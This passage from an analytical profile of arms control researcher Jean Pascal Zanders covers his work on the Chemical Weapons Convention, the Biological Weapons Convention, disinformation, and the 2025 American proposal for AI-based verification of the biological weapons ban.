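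His argument is weakest in its reliance on the forms. He said that putting more emphasis on them and gradually widening their scope was the only workable way towards stronger measures, even though he had just shown that they barely affected trust between governments. Clearer questions and translation would fix some of the problems he listed, but would not convince a suspicious government that the answers were true.

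### Advising the governments

In June 2008 Zanders joined the EUISS in Paris as a senior research fellow. The institute, an EU agency since 2002, provides analysis for the EU's foreign and security policy. He wrote mainly on chemical and biological weapons, including a paper for the BTWC's seventh review conference in 2011. The institute's author page also lists press comments on Iran's enriched uranium, synthetic biology and whether terrorists might use mustard gas. In 2009 he began working as an expert with the Belgian and EU delegations, a role he kept after leaving the institute.

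His move from monitoring governments to advising them was less abrupt than it appears from the dates. The EU paid the full cost of the Joint Action, one of his organisation's main projects, and the government holding the EU presidency was responsible for the work. His study of the review conference, which an EU agency published in the same year, included a chapter on the EU's own policy, so he was assessing the policy of a body that funded his organisation's work.

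The EUISS states that authors alone are responsible for the views in its Chaillot Papers, and Zanders continued to criticise Western governments. In 2006 he wrote that the Australia Group's closed decision-making made developing countries suspicious of its motives, much as he had argued in the 1990s. In 2013 he complained that many of the national offices that CWC parties must set up were "barely a letterbox address". These examples concern the United States, the Western group or treaty parties in general, so they are weaker evidence of how freely he could criticise Belgium or the EU.

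### The CWC after the stockpiles

In Paris, Zanders worked on what would become of the CWC once states had destroyed their declared weapons. In a talk at Wilton Park in England, *The CWC Beyond the 2012 Destruction Deadline*, Zanders (2011) warned that delays in destruction might lead governments to put off adapting the treaty. In September 2012 the EUISS discussed the subject in Brussels with officials from 20 countries. Zanders edited the papers from the meeting into a report, *The future of the CWC in the post-destruction phase* (Balci, Guthrie and colleagues, 2013), which came out just before the treaty's third review conference.

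By January 2013, states had destroyed 78% of the roughly 71,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Libya, Russia and the United States had missed the final deadline of April 2012. The negotiators who finished the treaty in 1992 would have seen this as one of the worst possible breaches. But nobody protested when the three countries reported on their delays at the parties' meeting in November 2012. Zanders took this as a sign of the trust built up by years of inspections and open reporting.

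Much remained to be done apart from destruction. Of the 188 parties, 141 had passed laws or regulations to carry out the treaty, but only 89 had covered all the key areas. Eight states were still outside the treaty, including Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Syria. The OPCW also had to prevent new weapons programmes by monitoring a chemical industry that was spreading to more countries and changing its methods.

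Ralf Trapp, a German chemist, explained in his chapter how the threat had changed. In the 1970s negotiators wanted to detect secret stocks of thousands of tonnes, enough to affect a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. After Iraq used gas in the 1980s, they lowered the figure to between 50 and several hundred tonnes, and the treaty's thresholds for most industrial plants reflect this. A few kilograms of nerve agent or a few grams of a toxin could matter in a terrorist attack. Inspectors also had to prepare for microreactors, networks of tiny channels in which chemicals react as they flow. A producer can raise output by adding more channels instead of building a large plant.

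States could respond by adding chemicals to the treaty's schedules or by changing how the OPCW inspects plants that make unlisted chemicals. Trapp saw problems with both. The strictest schedule would severely restrict a new chemical's peaceful uses, while the others would miss it unless companies already made it in bulk. Inspecting smaller plants would extend inspections to biotechnology firms, which would probably object over secrecy and cost, as they had under the BTWC.

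Zanders's own chapter was about how the OPCW might fail. He argued that the treaty would have failed if the other parties did not respond to a violation, but not simply because a violation had occurred. He therefore suggested that governments rehearse the political decisions made before and after an inspection, as well as the inspection itself.

He also worried that inspectors who routinely checked for the chemicals of past wars might miss a new danger, and that governments might then cut the budget because the inspections seemed to offer little security. A separate danger was that independent trends might combine in a way nobody foresaw, as they did before the German gas attack of April 1915. Synthetic chemistry, mass production and new military doctrine had all developed openly, but only the stalemate in the trenches led to their combination in chemical warfare.

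He proposed a panel from several disciplines to look for such combinations and advise the OPCW's director-general on possible futures, alongside the existing board of scientists. He also wanted governments to decide whether the OPCW was an ordinary bureaucracy or a security institution. A security institution needs spare staff and equipment for emergencies that may never happen, even if keeping them looks wasteful in an annual budget.

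This is a useful way to frame the choice, but the chapter lacks detail. Zanders complained that nobody had defined success for the CWC, then left its parties to define it. He did not say how much spare capacity the OPCW needed or what it would cost.

The war in Syria soon tested the treaty. Zanders had mentioned fears that the Syrian government might use gas against the rebels, and a chemical attack was alleged near Aleppo on 19 March 2013, days before the report appeared. A week later he published a short paper on how the EU could help. He left the institute in May, but it published two more of his papers on Syria that September. The debate over whether to shrink the OPCW or give it other work continued after he left. According to the Clingendael Institute's *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), governments had still not made a clear decision after several years.

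## What has he done through The Trench since 2013?

Since leaving the EUISS in May 2013, Zanders has published much of his work himself on The Trench. Its 2025 archive contains short commentaries, speech notes, conference reports and one long history. He wrote about the first international conference of Pugwash Iraq, which marked the gassing of Halabja, and about the powerful painkiller fentanyl as a possible weapon. He also covered a seminar in Almaty on Kazakhstan's 2020 proposal for an international biosafety agency. In 2006 he had blamed many of the BTWC's problems on its lack of such an organisation.

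Much of the material comes from treaty meetings, and by his own count he has taken part in those of the BTWC for 29 years. So he hears things that readers usually can't check, such as what delegates say after a closed briefing. He also publishes his work himself, and he has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at treaty meetings while commenting publicly on the same treaties.

### Syria, the OPCW and help after an attack

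His two EUISS papers on Syria came out in September 2013, the month after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the CWC a month later. Earlier that year Zanders had argued that the OPCW should keep spare staff and equipment for emergencies, and its inspectors now had to oversee the destruction of Syria's arsenal during a civil war.

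From 2016 to 2019 he chaired the OPCW's advisory board on education and outreach. The board dates from 2015, according to *The Pugwash CBW Working Group & the CWC* (Rozei, 2025). Education becomes more important to the CWC as the stockpiles disappear. Inspectors cannot watch every laboratory, so the ban depends more on chemists who know about it and accept it.

In 2016 he also helped run a tabletop exercise in Geneva on Article VII of the BTWC. Under this article, parties promise to help a fellow party if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has put it in danger. The treaty doesn't say what a request for help must contain or who would coordinate the response. Participants worked through an outbreak that might have been deliberate, and they were reluctant to invoke the article. Asking for help under Article VII implies that someone has broken the treaty, which could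 make a conflict worse. A government that treats the outbreak as natural can go straight to the World Health Organization (WHO).

However, the WHO cannot fill the whole gap. At a Pugwash meeting in October 2025, participants warned that its staff could be accused of taking sides if it did more than provide health care after an attack. Someone else would have to establish where the disease came from.

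Governments are still working out how to put Article VII into practice. *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a study prepared under the leadership of the UN's disarmament office, covers the efforts since 2023. In one long-running dispute, Russia wants to keep emergency help separate from peaceful cooperation in biology, while most other parties think the two support each other.

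### A history of the Geneva Protocol

In July 2025, a month after the centenary of the Geneva Protocol, Zanders published a 107-page history of it on The Trench. His 1996 article had used the 1925 debates to make a point about export controls. The new history covers the protocol's origins and negotiation, and examines why Poland insisted on including bacteriological weapons. The 1925 conference lasted six weeks and ended with three agreements. Only 26 of the 44 delegations had the authority to sign.

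His notes for a speech in Geneva that March help explain why Poland's addition mattered. The idea of poison once included disease, but people began to separate the two in the nineteenth century as doctors came to accept that germs cause illness. By the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, diplomats also distinguished natural poisons from the gases that industry could make. A ban on poison gas therefore did not clearly cover germs.

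The BTWC also had its fiftieth anniversary that year, and Zanders (2025) discussed both anniversaries in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*, written for VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification. On its anniversary the convention had 188 parties and nine states had not joined, though Comoros and Kiribati did so later in 2025. In SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London concludes that the anniversaries reaffirmed the strength of the ban but also showed how hard it is to build institutions around it.

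### Disinformation and "lawfare"

Zanders's 2024 talk for the French disarmament group, which he published on The Trench, was mainly about disinformation and "lawfare", a threat that the BTWC and the CWC share. By "lawfare" he meant using a treaty's own provisions and procedures to spread doubt about established facts. He set aside artificial intelligence (AI) and other technical advances, though he did not deny that they matter.

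Zanders had just come from the CWC's annual meeting in The Hague, where he heard the worst disinformation he could remember. Syria claimed that it had never used chemical weapons and that Western countries were supplying them to terrorists. Russia presented what it called evidence that the West was supplying chemical weapons to Ukraine. He objected most to accusations against the OPCW for investigating chemical attacks and identifying those responsible, which is part of its mandate.

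His main example for the BTWC was Russia's campaign after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia accused Ukraine of developing biological weapons in its laboratories with American and European help, and raised the charge several times at the UN Security Council. That summer it called a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's parties, a procedure they had rarely used. In October, after the meeting did not produce the result it wanted, Russia became the first party to use Article VI, the treaty's procedure for complaints to the Security Council.

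Russia's request for an investigation needed nine votes in the Council. The ten elected members all abstained, so it failed without a veto. Zanders thought this was important because Russia could not then claim that France, Britain and the United States had vetoed an inquiry.

The procedures therefore withstood this attempt. Zanders was more worried about the doubt such campaigns leave behind, but he gave examples of false claims rather than evidence of how much they had reduced trust. He also left open the practical problem that a complaints procedure has to be available to every party, even one acting in bad faith, because nobody can be sure in advance which complaints are honest.

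Better verification would not end the problem either, since the CWC has inspectors and they have become a target too. Zanders proposed that people trace claims to their sources and publish what they find. That may help expose a false claim, but it would not stop a government from abusing the rules.

In July 2026 The Trench republished an article on open-source intelligence, the use of public information in investigations. The Trench's introduction argues that the same governments, academics and activists often appear in one dispute after another, sometimes as accusers and sometimes as defenders, and that some plant claims years before an incident to make a later accusation seem plausible.

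*Evidence Poisoning*, an article by the Dutch investigations specialist Nico Dekens, covers investigations in general. Dekens uses the term "evidence poisoning" for false or misleading material that investigators later mistake for evidence. For example, someone might post a fake screenshot, which others repost and a low-quality website turns into an article. An AI tool then summarises all of this, and an analyst who finds five references may not notice that they go back to one screenshot. Real material can mislead too, such as an old video with a new date. Dekens advises analysts to treat an AI answer only as a lead and to reconstruct the chain of sources themselves.

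### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BTWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had mostly avoided the subject of verification since.

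Zanders was sceptical from the start but waited until after the BTWC meetings in December to comment. In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he noted that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. Trump did not explain what the system would check or what AI would do in it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Zanders argued that a real initiative should have produced a concept note, a working paper for the December meetings or at least an explanation from an official.

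He also studied a recording to separate the prepared text from Trump's improvised remarks. He concluded that the verification passage was scripted and so probably had the administration's approval, but that Trump knew little about it. Trump's unfamiliarity is much weaker evidence than the missing documents, because a president can read out a serious policy without knowing its details. Zanders also repeated a rumour, which he noted was unconfirmed, that Health Secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. had pushed for the passage late in the drafting.

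Zanders writes that the public heard nothing more about the proposal for over two months, but American officials mentioned it in that time. On 22 October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would apply AI and other modern tools to the BTWC's "enforcement, verification and implementation". In the committee's general debate, the United States (2025) said Trump had encouraged countries to join an American-led AI verification initiative. Neither statement described how the system would work, so his main criticism still holds.

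The BTWC's Working Group met in Geneva from 8 to 12 December. The parties had set it up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, including verification. The United States briefed several governments beforehand but submitted no paper on its proposal. One person at the briefing told Zanders, in effect, that there was enough to keep officials busy for a couple of years but no concrete plan. The parties' annual meeting was scheduled for 15 to 17 December but lasted only one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

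On that day, 15 December, the United States held a lunchtime event with officials from four departments. The description on UNODA's website included the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could:

- improve the confidence-building forms and help governments collect the information for them
- flag research that might be a cause for concern
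- help countries monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and investigate who was responsible
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that criminals or terrorists could not obtain dangerous material

DiNanno said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking and international cooperation but did not mention AI. The other officials talked mostly about uses of AI such as drug development and tracking pandemics. An NGO representative asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people's confidence in it. Zanders reports that the speakers avoided the questions.

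He concluded that the officials had described AI tools for carrying out the treaty at home and preparing for attacks, but no verification system. Some of the tools could become part of one, but governments would first have to agree on what information to hand over, who would run the software and what would happen when it found something suspicious. The officials addressed none of this. DiNanno's wording was also much more cautious than Trump's.

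### What could AI do for the treaty?

The speech prompted other authors to work out what AI might contribute. Zanders lists several, including James Revill, Glenn Cross, Lucas Fluegel and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. He says they welcomed the idea cautiously and outlined in broad terms how AI could support verification or help with the forms.

The Georgetown Security Studies Review argues for remote analysis on practical grounds. Governments are reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, and a laboratory can remove evidence quickly. AI could instead compare the confidence-building forms with public and commercial information in many languages.

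This would ease two problems that Zanders had pointed out: the UN did not translate the forms, and very few countries had the resources to analyse them. Software could do much of that work and might detect, for instance, that a government had left out a laboratory whose scientists publish regularly.

It would be much less useful against a government that hides a programme well. The Soviet Union declared only defensive work, and an AI system with only false forms and public sources may find nothing that contradicts the forms. Those sources may also contain the planted material that Dekens warns about. If a system treats repeated claims as independent, a campaign like Russia's could lead it to flag an innocent laboratory.

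SIPRI (2026) also covers information from inside laboratories. More laboratories now handle dangerous organisms, and many have replaced paper records with digital ones, so software has far more detail to analyse. SIPRI sees uses for AI and for distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter, in laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. But the BTWC does not require laboratories to give such records to anyone abroad, so using them for international verification would need a new agreement. That need revives the argument over secrecy that helped to defeat the protocol in 2001.

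At the October 2025 meeting, Pugwash participants asked how AI could detect anomalies in the life sciences at all. A system needs a reliable picture of normal work to recognise something unusual, and research methods keep changing. Lentzos was more hopeful in her *Statement on Biological Weapons* to the UN the same month (Lentzos, 2025). She called the renewed interest in verification, including with AI, an opportunity to modernise the treaty, provided that governments use it to build confidence and cooperation.

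The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) gives a political reason to take the proposal more seriously than Zanders did. It regards the speech as a meaningful change in American rhetoric after decades of vague answers to calls for legally binding verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Even without a plan, a president's public support could make it easier for other governments to bring the United States into talks. Whether it did depends on what American diplomats said in the negotiations that followed.

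### Where the proposal stands

Richard Guthrie, Zanders's successor at SIPRI, writes daily reports on the BTWC meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which Zanders used to direct. Guthrie mentions no American plan for AI verification in his reports on the Working Group's February and August 2026 sessions.

They do show what the United States wanted from future talks. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records a consensus in February that the 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require parties to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted it to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation.

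In August, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The American position had therefore changed less than Trump's speech suggested. The United States accepted more talks, but its diplomats were still cautious about what the talks might lead to.

AI did come up in other ways. The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. During the session, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, helped hold two discussions on scientific advice and on how technical tools could support the treaty.

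According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the August session. The figure can mislead because governments may withdraw their agreement to any part unless all of them accept the whole, as CBW Events had explained when the session opened. Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, warned that the process could collapse. A few delegates were privately wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol instead on matters such as investigating alleged attacks.

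The parties had still not agreed on the final text when the last session opened on 7 December 2026. The session was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates on the opening day to agree on the report that week. He also warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to use biology destructively.

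### The Pugwash programme

Zanders has also returned to group work through Pugwash, where he now leads the wider programme on chemical and biological weapons and sits on the Council, according to Pugwash's *Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The programme holds webinars and workshops and publishes research papers. In 2024 the Council decided to revive its working group on these weapons, which had been inactive for more than a decade. The group, which Pugwash had restarted once before in 1992, is the successor to the one that led to the SIPRI project.

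More than 75 people joined the group's first online meeting on 3 October 2025, which Zanders opened with his co-coordinator, Lizeka Tandwa of South Africa. Several participants wanted the group to give priority to verification of the BTWC. They suggested that governments test possible measures in voluntary exercises, since a realistic trial might answer some of the usual objections. Participants also warned against following every new technological fashion, since an assassin or saboteur may still find an old poison useful. Neither convention defines "war" or "armed conflict", so it may be unclear when parties can act against such attacks.

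At the Working Group's August 2026 session, the programme distributed its first briefing note, which Zanders wrote with Tandwa, Maria Espona of Argentina, Animesh Roul of India and Miranda Smith of the United States. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) summarises its three aims for the treaty: a permanent institutional structure, a verification regime and a way to review advances in science and technology.

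The Working Group's draft report matches the note most closely on scientific review, with detailed plans for an advisory body. It would also add staff to the treaty's small support unit and create a new body for international cooperation, but these changes would still fall far short of an organisation like the OPCW. The draft's only provision for verification is another round of talks.
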